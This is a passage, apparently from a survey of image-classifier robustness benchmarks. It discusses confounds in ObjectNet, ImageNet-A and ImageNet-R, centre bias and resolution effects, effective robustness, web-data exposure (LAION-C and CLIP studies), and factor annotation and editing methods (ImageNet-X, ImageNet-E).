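| Bounding box | 78.0% |
| Segmentation mask | 80.3% |

Accuracy differs clearly between whole pictures and boxes, but the difference between boxes and masks is only seven of the 300 test pictures, which is too few to show that masks help.

The background's effect also varies between networks. When Taesiri and colleagues blacked out everything outside the object's box in ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75% to 68.02%. When they blacked out the box instead, the network still labelled 6.18% of the pictures correctly, about 60 times the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes, so it had been using some information from the surroundings. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes experiments on ObjectPose, a set that let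 the experimenters change the background and the object's pose separately. A plain grey background lowered the accuracy of most networks but raised that of the strongest ones. Rotating the background behind an upright object harmed only the weak networks. An estimate of the background's effect on one classifier's accuracy therefore cannot be applied to another.

### Pictures that people find hard

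The difficulty of the pictures for people may also have changed between ImageNet and ObjectNet. While drawing his boxes, Borji noticed objects he could identify only by the writing on them, objects hidden by the hand that held them, and a printer in very dim light. Some labels were wrong, and some classes overlapped, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths. He judged that many of the pictures are hard for people too, and that pictures that were easy or hard for ResNet-152 tended to look the same way to him.

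This was one person's inspection, without a count. Barbu and colleagues reported that seven annotators reached about 95% in preliminary tests, but these annotators named the objects in a scene, which is easier than choosing the one labelled object. Neither result shows how much of the classifiers' loss of accuracy comes from pictures that people would also get wrong. Measuring this would require giving people the same pictures and list of classes, then comparing the classifiers' accuracy on pictures that people find equally difficult. Engstrom and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ImageNet-V2, using selection frequency.

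ObjectNet used 50,000 real pictures to weaken the link between a class and its usual room and pose, which no collection of web photographs does. Each picture comes with a record of the rotation, viewpoint and room that the worker was asked for, so others can redo the breakdown with better statistics. Borji's criticism accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. He added 30 points, the most that cropping could plausibly contribute, to the best published scores, and the networks were still at least 15 points below their ImageNet accuracy. Rotation and viewpoint probably cause some of the remaining drop, but their effect is mixed with that of unusual examples, poor lighting and faulty labels.

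### Many styles in one score

ImageNet-R leaves more factors uncontrolled because it combines many kinds of rendition in one score. A cartoon lighthouse has flat colours, altered proportions and perhaps no background. A toy lighthouse has real light and shadow but the wrong material, and it may stand on a carpet. A tattoo of a lighthouse bends with the skin. ResNet-50's 56-point drop on this mixture therefore can't be attributed to any single style.

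The score also depends on the proportions of the mixture. If a classifier recognised 60% of toys and 20% of line drawings, it would score 40% on an even mix of the two and 30% on a set with three drawings for every toy. Changing the proportions could also reverse the ranking of two classifiers if one were better at toys and the other at drawings.

Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-R to test the idea that networks rely too heavily on texture. Training a ResNet-50 on images distorted by AugMix and their own method, DeepAugment, reduced its error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. This fits the texture explanation, since such distortions often disturb texture. But the distortions and the renditions in ImageNet-R also change other things, so the result cannot rule out a different cause.

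The same paper contains a more controlled comparison. StreetView StoreFronts is a set of shopfront pictures from Google StreetView that a classifier must sort into 20 types of business. The training pictures come from North America, from 2019 and from a new camera system, and each test set changes one of these attributes and keeps the other two. A ResNet-50 made errors on 27.2% of unseen pictures like the training ones, 28.6% with the old camera, 27.7% and 28.3% for the two earlier years, and 56.7% for France. Country clearly affected the error rate much more than camera or year did. However, changing the country still changes several things together, which the team describes as differences in architecture and shopfront design.

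Another of their sets, DeepFashion Remixed, tests the recognition of clothes. The score is mean average precision, a measure for pictures with several labels, and higher is better. The training pictures show clothes with medium occlusion, meaning that something hides part of the garment. A ResNet-50's score fell from 77.6 to 41.2 on pictures with heavy occlusion. It also fell, to 51.5, on pictures with slight or no occlusion, although the clothes were easier to see. The network may have adapted to partly hidden clothes, or fully visible clothes may also differ in kind or in how people photograph them. Keeping the other recorded attributes fixed doesn't rule out the second explanation, because unrecorded attributes can still change along with occlusion.

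### Zoom and position

Framing is where the object lies in the picture and how much of the picture it fills. It depends partly on the photographer and partly on the tester, who resizes and crops every picture before giving it to the network. A tester can therefore change the framing of an existing test set and measure the effect.

Taesiri and colleagues did this in 2023, with the 324 crops they later used to build ImageNet-Hard. They resized each picture so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They then divided it into a three-by-three grid and took a 224-by-224-pixel crop centred on each cell. Large sizes zoom in on part of the picture, while small sizes shrink the whole picture and leave the rest of the crop black.

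A picture counted as correct at one of the nine positions if the network labelled it correctly at any of the sizes tried there. After redundant crops were dropped, each position had about 25 sizes on average. The central position did best on every test set. For ResNet-50, its lead over the worst position was about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with one to five points on the other sets. The outer positions are at a disadvantage because, when a square picture is resized to 256 pixels, it fills less than half of a corner crop. But this disadvantage is much the same for ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the lead is small, so it cannot explain the large leads on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

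Both sets thus have a strong centre bias. Taesiri and colleagues point to the long, narrow format of phone pictures as a cause in ObjectNet. The guide box on the workers' screens may also have contributed. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that the objects in ObjectNet are largely centred. A high score on either set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognise objects near the edge of an image.

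The bias also makes a classifier's accuracy easy to raise. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet-A picture and cropped its centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 14.58%. Their introduction gives the starting accuracy as 0.09%, while their results table gives 0.21% for the standard crop. The difference is nine of the 7,500 pictures, which a slightly different way of resizing could explain. The rise is more than 14 points from either figure.

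ResNet-50 provides weak evidence, however, because ImageNet-A consists of images it misclassified, so almost any new crop could improve its score. Networks that weren't used to filter the images provide better evidence. Taesiri and colleagues had each network classify many enlarged crops and took its most confident answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct label. On ImageNet-A, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 2.69% to 11.55% and ViT-B/32's from 9.64% to 24.69%. The same method had little effect on ObjectNet, where ViT-B/32 gained two percentage points and ResNet-50 lost nearly two.

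Zooming into the centre raised the accuracy of all five ImageNet-trained networks on both sets, but CLIP's accuracy fell when the team zoomed either in or out from the usual size of 256 pixels. They suggest that CLIP already picks out the relevant part of the picture, or that it needs some background to recognise an object.

A tighter crop, like Borji's boxes, both enlarges the object and removes its surroundings. Taesiri and colleagues used an object detector and found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than in ImageNet, although the difference was barely statistically significant for ObjectNet. Their cropping experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from larger objects and how much from fewer distractions.

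### Why the best of 324 crops flatters a model

The highest accuracies in the zoom study come from counting an image as correct if any of its 324 crops gets the right label. By this measure, even AlexNet reaches 90.03% on ImageNet. But the network does not identify which crop gets the right label, and a person can do so only by looking at the answer.

Repeated attempts raise such a score quickly. If a classifier had a 1% chance of being right on each crop, and the crops were independent, it would be right at least once in 324 attempts for 96% of pictures. Real crops of one picture resemble each other, so the effect is weaker but still present. Taesiri and colleagues therefore give a baseline for random guessing by a guesser who never names the same class twice. It is the number of attempts divided by the number of classes, up to a maximum of 100%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, ImageNet-A has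 200, and ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, standard crop | ResNet-50, best of 36 | Guessing, 36 attempts | ResNet-50, best of 324 | Guessing, 324 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75 | 94.46 | 3.60 | 96.78 | 32.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21 | 55.68 | 18.00 | 66.68 | 100 |
| ObjectNet | 36.18 | 69.60 | 31.85 | 76.83 | 100 |

On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a guesser with 324 attempts beats the network, so the network's best-of-324 score there is no evidence of skill. The network does much better against a guesser with 36 attempts, but that comparison isn't quite fair. For each network and test set, the team searched for the 36 crops that together gave a correct answer on the most pictures, and the guesser gets no such help. The gap on ImageNet is far too wide for this to explain, but it matters more on ObjectNet, where 36 guesses alone reach almost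 32%.

The centre's leads of 25 and 23 points are also differences between best-of-many scores. They are good evidence that the useful crops lie in the middle of the picture, but they don't show that a network's ordinary accuracy would fall by 25 points if the objects moved to the edge.

### Test resolution

Djolonga and colleagues changed the size of objects while keeping their surroundings in view. Random training crops tend to make objects look larger than the standard test crop does. For example, a crop that covers a quarter of the picture, with the same proportions, doubles the width of everything in it when enlarged to full size. Raising the resolution of the test pictures makes objects cover more pixels, as they do in training.

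The team tested a range of networks in three ways. First, they ran each network at the resolution its makers recommend. Second, they tried eight resolutions from 64 to 768 pixels and kept the best result. Third, they applied FixRes, which briefly trains the network further on its original training pictures, prepared like test pictures and at a higher resolution. They again kept the best result.

A better resolution, without retraining, clearly raised accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for most networks, and FixRes often raised it further. FixRes made almost no difference on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Training with central crops sometimes helped on ObjectNet even at the original resolution. Gains on the other test sets were smaller. Accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet-V2, and on the video sets it rose only for the smaller networks. It hardly changed on ImageNet-C, because those pictures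 are already cropped to 224 pixels and enlarging them adds no detail. FixRes brought no further gain for BiT, a family of large networks from Google that had already had this kind of training, but a change of preprocessing considerably improved their accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

These gains are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best resolution using the test results. They acknowledge this and note that nobody has labelled images from an unknown future shift to guide the choice. A higher resolution also gives the network finer detail and more computation, so object size is not the only thing that changes.

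Zooming in cuts away the surroundings, while raising the resolution largely keeps them. But both enlarge the object and reveal more of its detail, and both raised the scores of ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Part of the apparent robustness gap on these test sets was therefore most likely a mismatch in object size between training and testing. That part doesn't measure how well a classifier handles unusual poses or misleading backgrounds, which the sets were meant to test, and a tester can remove some of it without making the classifier any better at recognising objects.

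The experiments date from 2020 and 2023, and newer networks may respond differently, as CLIP already did. A tester can check a newer network by running it at several central zooms and resolutions. The tester chooses the best setting on half of the pictures, then reports accuracy on the other half alongside the score at the default setting. The same check should be part of any comparison between two networks whose makers recommend different resolutions, since a lead of a few points may come from a difference in the object's size in each network's input.

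## Checking whether a score still measures robustness

Suppose a tester runs two classifiers at suitable resolutions, and one scores five points higher on ObjectNet. That classifier may cope better with unusual poses and rooms. It may also just be better at recognising objects in any picture, in which case its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would have predicted most of the lead. Or its training data may have included many pictures like ObjectNet's, so the test images differed little from what it was trained on. Published scores are enough to check the second explanation, but checking the third requires some knowledge of the training data.

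### What robustness metrics add to ImageNet accuracy

Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 39 models on 23 robustness metrics to find out how much information the metrics add beyond ImageNet accuracy. The models fell into 12 groups by design and training, including ordinary ResNets, models pretrained on unlabelled images, and models trained on datasets much larger than ImageNet.

The team reasoned that a metric can guide design choices only if it separates models that ImageNet accuracy does not. They therefore trained logistic regression classifiers, which predict a category from a few numbers, to guess which group a model came from. One classifier received only the model's ImageNet accuracy, while others also received one or two robustness metrics. If a metric just rises and falls with ImageNet accuracy, adding it will not improve the guesses.

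Most metrics improved them very little. Those based on new photographs or video helped most, though still not much, and those that reuse ImageNet's own pictures, as ImageNet-C does, helped least. The best pair was ObjectNet and the YouTube video set, but several other pairs did about as well within the statistical error. In a second analysis, the team predicted each metric from ImageNet accuracy with a straight line and looked for shared patterns in the prediction errors. Only one pattern was stronger than they would expect from randomly shuffled scores. This suggests that, for these 39 models, the metrics together measured roughly one thing besides ImageNet accuracy.

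The team also trained each model further on 19 new tasks, with 1,000 labelled pictures per task. The tasks ranged from naming flowers to reading medical scans and judging distances. Average robustness correlated with average performance on these tasks at 0.73, but ImageNet accuracy predicted that performance just as well. When the team subtracted ImageNet accuracy from average robustness, the correlation fell to 0.12. (Subtraction is a crude correction. It removes the influence of ImageNet accuracy completely only if robustness rises by one point for every point on ImageNet.)

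Djolonga and colleagues caution that a different set of models might give different results. Their set had about three models per group, which is very little for a classifier to learn from. Guessing a model's group is also an indirect test of a metric, since two equally robust groups should get the same score. Still, the scores overlap so much that high accuracy on six of these test sets shouldn't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

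### Effective robustness

A more direct approach is to compare each model with others of the same ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model, one trained on ImageNet without a special robustness technique. To estimate β, the team converted each standard model's two accuracies from p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They then plotted the converted accuracies against each other and fitted a line. If a shifted set covers only some ImageNet classes, acc₁ is the accuracy on those classes.

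In the example below, the accuracies of models A and B come from an illustration by Taori and colleagues. The expected values and the two standard models are invented.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Ratio of shifted to ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points | 0.94 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81% | −5 points | 0.84 |
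| Standard model C | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Standard model D | 90% | 81% | 81% | 0 | 0.90 |

Model B has higher shifted accuracy than A, so someone who needs to label the shifted pictures should prefer B. But B does worse on those pictures than a standard model with the same unshifted accuracy, while A does better than a standard model that matches it. Effective robustness is therefore useful for judging training methods, but a poor way to choose which model to use.

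Effective robustness can mislead by itself, because a method can raise it by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, f′ is the model with the robustness technique, and f is the same model without it. Adversarial training, which trains on pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes, shows why both measures are necessary. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the shifted test than ResNet-50s without the technique.

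Some papers instead use the ratio in the last column of the table. Ponnock also calls this ratio "effective robustness", while noting that it differs from Taori and colleagues' measure. The ratio is easy to compute and needs no reference models, but standard model D has a higher ratio than standard model C only because D is more accurate. Ponnock found a real case in which the two measures disagree. Across 15 training runs of small vision transformers, the ratio rose with the length of training (correlation 0.978), while robustness measured against a fitted baseline fell. Ponnock's main comparisons avoid this problem by pairing models of equal or nearly equal ordinary accuracy, which both measures rank the same way.

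### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and computed their effective robustness. The printed counts are 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data, which add up to only 194.

The standard models lay very close to the trend lines. The line accounted for nearly all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on the YouTube anchor frames. Most models with a robustness technique lay near the same lines, so any improvement in their shifted accuracy over an older model's was about what their ordinary accuracy predicted.

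Every model is scored on the same two test sets, so anything that makes the shifted images harder for all models lowers the whole line. For example, the lower selection frequencies in ImageNet-V2 have little effect on a model's distance from the line. But a line can't correct for a filter that affects some models more than others. On ImageNet-A, which was filtered using ResNet-50, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so the team had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50.

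Models trained on far more data were the main exceptions to the trend on new photographs, but the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra pictures, dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. However, a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23.

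The number of pictures alone therefore cannot explain the gains. The team trained further models on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's pictures, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Less data lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the line. These experiments only removed pictures from ImageNet, so they could not show the effect of adding new kinds of picture. Djolonga and colleagues increased a large ResNet's training set from about one million to 13 million pictures from the full ImageNet collection. They also trained it for longer, and errors on most of the shifted sets fell by 20% to 30%, a larger improvement than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

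### From corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to computed corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts, which makes ImageNet-C a poor substitute for new photographs. Among models outside the standard group, the correlation between average effective robustness on 38 kinds of corruption and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors, but models trained on blurred or brightened pictures still gained little on new photographs.

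Renditions are an exception. On ImageNet-R, training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and improved its raw accuracy by 5.7 points. Synthetic training can evidently help with some natural shifts. The corruptions in the study also alter the whole image, so the weak correlation does not show whether tests that move or resize an object predict performance on photographs.

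### Why blur is no longer new

A good score on blurred pictures is evidence of robustness only if the model has not learned from blurred pictures. That was a reasonable assumption for models trained only on ImageNet. But many newer models are trained on pictures and captions collected from the web with little filtering, and the web has many blurry phone photos, grainy night shots, snow scenes and images degraded by repeated JPEG compression.

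For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images from the web, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images for all four families of corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Models trained on web data also have high and very similar scores on ImageNet-C. The scores alone cannot show whether these models became more robust or were trained on the same kinds of damage.

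As a remedy, the team built LAION-C, a test set with six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They sorted 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, and took 273 validation images for each broad class. Applying every distortion at five strengths gave about 131,000 test images. With 16 classes, random guessing would score 6.25%.

Nineteen students made 11,400 judgements to provide a human comparison. For each judgement, a student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The table compares their accuracy with that of ResNet-50 and EVA-G, a large transformer with the highest average in the team's main results.

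| Distortion | What it does to the picture | EVA-G | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 48.8% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent line segments | 53.6% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 70.8% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
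| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | 97.2% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other pictures | 53.4% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | | 67.5% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a smaller sample. Newer ones may do better.

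Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat people on unfamiliar distortions. But the people had a time limit, and only about six of them saw each distortion, because each participant was shown two of the six. The models' largest leads are on pictures where much of the object is covered or its brightness is altered. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and the team suspects that models then use what is left of the background. A correct label in such a case isn't evidence that the model recognised the object. Models and people also made different mistakes. On the team's measure of agreement, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical patterns of right and wrong answers, no model scored much above 0.4.

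The evidence that LAION-C is new to web-trained models is good but indirect. It is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is on a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 70 versus 40). Models also score lower on it, but that could be because the distortions destroy the information needed to classify the pictures. To rule this out, the team trained a large CLIP-based transformer further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, so enough information remains to classify most of the pictures. The result also shows how much training on a test's distortions can raise a robustness score. LAION-C will lose its value if its distortions enter the training data of later models, so the team asks others not to train on it.

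### Near-copies and familiar styles

Web collections also contain pictures that closely resemble those in the natural test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled 69% of the duplicated sketches but only 35% of the sketches without a similar training picture.

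This difference doesn't prove that the duplicates helped. Clear drawings of popular subjects may be both common on the web and easy to recognise. So the team removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s(t, x) between a test picture t and a training picture x by comparing the numerical summaries that a CLIP model produces for each. For every test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted each LAION picture x for which

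s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training pictures z

Removing 8.3 million of about 200 million training pictures left a set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected from the trend for ImageNet-trained models. The team concluded that close matches between training and test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

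They acknowledged that deleting the sketches most like a test sketch of a dog leaves thousands of sketches of other things, from which a model can learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of the data from which the earlier study had removed close matches to six test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 11 million, were still renditions.

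This time they removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and kept only pictures that the classifiers sorted with high confidence. This left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models on equally large sets with and without renditions, and tested them on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, clip art and drawings from the DomainNet benchmark, after removing test pictures of the wrong style.

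| Training pictures (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The last row is the most informative because the team only replaced some natural pictures with renditions, whereas a random sample differs from the natural pictures in many ways, including a large share of ambiguous images. The replacement more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed it on natural pictures. The two studies are compatible, because near-copies of the test pictures contributed little while familiarity with the style contributed a lot. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, since the filter had a target precision of 98% and could have let through about a million pictures of the wrong kind. The models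 were small by web standards, but the loss was similar for training sets from four to 57 million pictures, so larger models probably depend on exposure too.

Exposure to renditions does not explain effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where the model trained only on natural pictures had about as much as those trained on the full mixture. Web photographs might contain more odd angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet, which would be another form of exposure, but such photographs would be hard to separate out for a similar experiment. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the pictures in ImageNet-A do not form a recognisable category that one could remove.

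### Interpreting a high score

Effective robustness is harder to interpret for models trained on web data, because its baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet. In a 2023 study, adding ImageNet's training images to LAION raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy from 44.8% to 44.0%. The higher ImageNet accuracy raised the ObjectNet accuracy expected from the baseline, so CLIP's effective robustness fell sharply even though its actual ObjectNet accuracy barely changed. Part of a web-trained model's effective robustness can therefore reflect its lack of training on ImageNet. Comparing it with other models trained on similar data is fairer.

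One test set is not enough to support a claim of general robustness. OpenAI's original CLIP and an open version trained on LAION-400M have the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (63.4% and 62.9%). OpenAI's model scores higher on ImageNet-A (31.4% versus 21.6%) but lower on ImageNet-R (69.2% versus 73.5%) and ImageNet-Sketch (42.3% versus 49.4%). Neither model is more robust overall, and differences in their training data most likely explain why each does better on different test sets.

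A claim of general robustness is stronger if a model beats others with similar accuracy on ordinary images across several unrelated shifts, including some that its training data are known to lack. If the developer keeps the training data secret, a tester can't rule out, for any public test set, that the training data included similar images. A museum that wants to sort drawings can still rely on a high ImageNet-R score, because it doesn't matter to the museum how the model learned to recognise them. But an engineer worried about conditions the training data didn't cover learns much less from the same score.

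## Choosing a way to control the factors

An engineer worried about small or badly lit objects would learn more from a test that varies only the objects' size or the lighting. Making such a test usually means altering or replacing photographs, and the methods for doing so differ in how much they control and what they distort.

### The argument for control

The case for controlled synthetic benchmarks rests on three claims, and each is open to objection.

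One is that to blame a failure on a factor, a tester must vary that factor and hold the rest fixed. Let A(a, z) be a classifier's accuracy on pictures with object size a and all other factors at the values z. The effect of changing the size from a to a′ is

A(a′, z) − A(a, z)

with the same z in both terms. If z also changes, as it does between ImageNet and ObjectNet, the difference no longer measures the effect of size. The main objection to this claim is that the answer holds only for the chosen z. Shrinking a dog might cost five points of accuracy on a lawn and 25 in a crowded street. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The objection is sound against a test that uses a single z, and the remedy is to repeat the comparison at many values of z. A full cross product, a design that includes every combination of the chosen factor values,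 does this most thoroughly.

Photographing every combination of factors would take too many pictures. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, so photographing one object from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in every combination would take 100 million pictures. ObjectNet's plan had only 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation per class, but the classes it shares with ImageNet have, on average, enough pictures to cover at most 27% of those combinations.

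A tester can estimate the average effect of each factor without testing every combination. In a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 combinations, each value of each factor appears about 100 times, and the other factors balance out on average. That is enough if the tester pools several classes, and sampling is a sensible way to shrink a synthetic test too. But covering all of ImageNet would still require a million photographs taken to specification, and the sample would give little information about particular combinations, such as small objects in dim light near the edge of the image.

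The last claim is that composed or rendered images can supply the missing combinations, because a program can put the same object anywhere. The objection is that these images may not be realistic enough. Unnatural edges may cause errors, or object size may affect a classifier differently in real scenes, and only a comparison with photographs can show how much this matters. Comparing synthetic images with each other removes part of the problem, because a defect that lowers accuracy equally on all of them cancels out. But some defects affect certain images more than others. For example, halving the width of a pasted object doubles the length of its outline relative to its area, so rough edges could make small objects seem harder to classify than they are.

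### Annotating photographs

The least intrusive method is to annotate existing photographs without changing them. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) does this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. One annotator per image compared it with three prototypes of its class, the images that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence. The annotator ticked which of 16 factors set the image apart, such as pose, background, colour, size, texture or another object in the way, and described the difference in words. Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the validation images and background for about 71%, so the team used the descriptions to pick one top factor per image.

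They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the classifier errs no more often on those images than on others. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual type within the class, such as a minivan among cars). So it mislabelled about a third of the images in each of these groups, compared with 16% overall.

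Across 2,200 models, the mistakes were similar regardless of architecture, amount of training data or use of robustness techniques. Most models did relatively badly on subcategory, texture and shape, and on images with blocked or multiple objects. Faulty labels may explain some of this agreement. Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's original labels are also less accurate for the factors on which the best models do worst. When a label is wrong, every model that names the object correctly is marked wrong.

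Annotating the factors in a picture doesn't remove the correlations between them. The example on the team's annotation form is a cow in water at a beach, with ticks for pose, partial view, a blocking object, small size, background and colour. If a classifier mislabels the cow, any of the six could be the reason, and choosing one as the top factor doesn't rule out the other five. In the validation set, unusual colours tend to occur with unusual patterns, and large objects with partial views. Factors also correlate with classes. For example, dogs vary more than other classes in pose and background, and less in colour and pattern.

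To isolate one factor, a tester could compare only images that match on the other 15, but 16 yes-or-no factors have 65,536 combinations, more than there are validation images. Some factors are rare even before matching. For example, only 80 images have a blocking object as their top factor, and an error rate of one third on that sample has a 95% margin of about ten points either way. The validation annotations also count an object's place in the frame as part of its pose, so a tester cannot use them to separate the two.

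The annotations are more reliable for comparing models, because every model sees the same pictures with the same correlations. The team trained ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed and the strength of one kind of random alteration to the training images. Stronger random colour changes made the networks more robust to colour and brightness, as expected, but less robust to pose. Because the team controlled the training, the colour changes did cause the shift in errors, though the "pose" label may still reflect other properties of those pictures.

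### Editing photographs

Editing a real photograph means changing one property while trying to keep the rest the same. For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited 4,352 photographs of animals from 373 ImageNet classes in 11 ways each, producing 47,872 images. They used a diffusion model, a network that makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

To shrink an animal, their program cuts it out along its mask and fills the hole with generated background. It adds noise to this background, which the diffusion model then removes in steps. At each step, the program inserts the smaller animal with a matching amount of noise, so that the animal and background blend. To edit the background, the program leaves the animal unchanged and steers everything around it towards more or less texture. It measures texture by adding up the strengths of all the spatial frequencies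 in the picture.

Blending the resized animals into the images, instead of just pasting them in, lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 50.64 to 32.59. This is a standard measure of how far one collection of images is from another, so the lower score means that the blended images were closer to the reference images.

The table shows the drop in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-50, ViT-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network). On the unedited photographs, they scored 92.69%, 95.38% and 96.42% respectively.

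| Edit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no intended change | 1.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 5.32 | 3.75 |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 8.43 | 4.86 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.34 | 10.98 | 6.04 |
| Animal as large as the frame allows | 2.71 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Animal resized to 10% of the picture | 7.25 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
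| Animal resized to 5% of the picture | 21.26 | 14.51 | 9.47 |
| Animal resized to 5% and moved | 26.46 | 18.82 | 12.40 |
| Animal rotated | 25.12 | 14.95 | 13.01 |

The top row controls for damage by the diffusion model, which is small, but not for the effects of filling the hole or steering the background. Simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy, although a plain background should make an animal easier to find. Some of the loss on busier backgrounds therefore probably comes from replacing a familiar background at all, or from traces of the editing. Measured against the simpler backgrounds, extra texture lowers accuracy by about six points for ResNet-50, not 13, and by about one point for ConvNeXt-B.

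The figures for moved animals also need careful reading, because they include the loss from shrinking. Large animals have little room to move, so Li and colleagues moved only those already resized to 5% of the picture. Moving the animal added only 5.2 of the 26.46 points lost. For all 16 models in their main comparison, the added loss was between 2.9 and 5.5 points. Position clearly mattered less than size in this test, although the raw losses alone don't show this.

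Editing requires a mask for every object, and the team chose animals because animals' surroundings tend to be less messy. They later edited 10,919 photographs from 919 classes and found average losses of 12.22 points for background edits and 22.21 for size edits, so the sensitivity is not limited to animals. To show how a tester can use a diagnosis, they gave objects in the 8,781 training images that had masks new backgrounds at random, and a ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.48% to 79.00%.

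### Pasting and rendering

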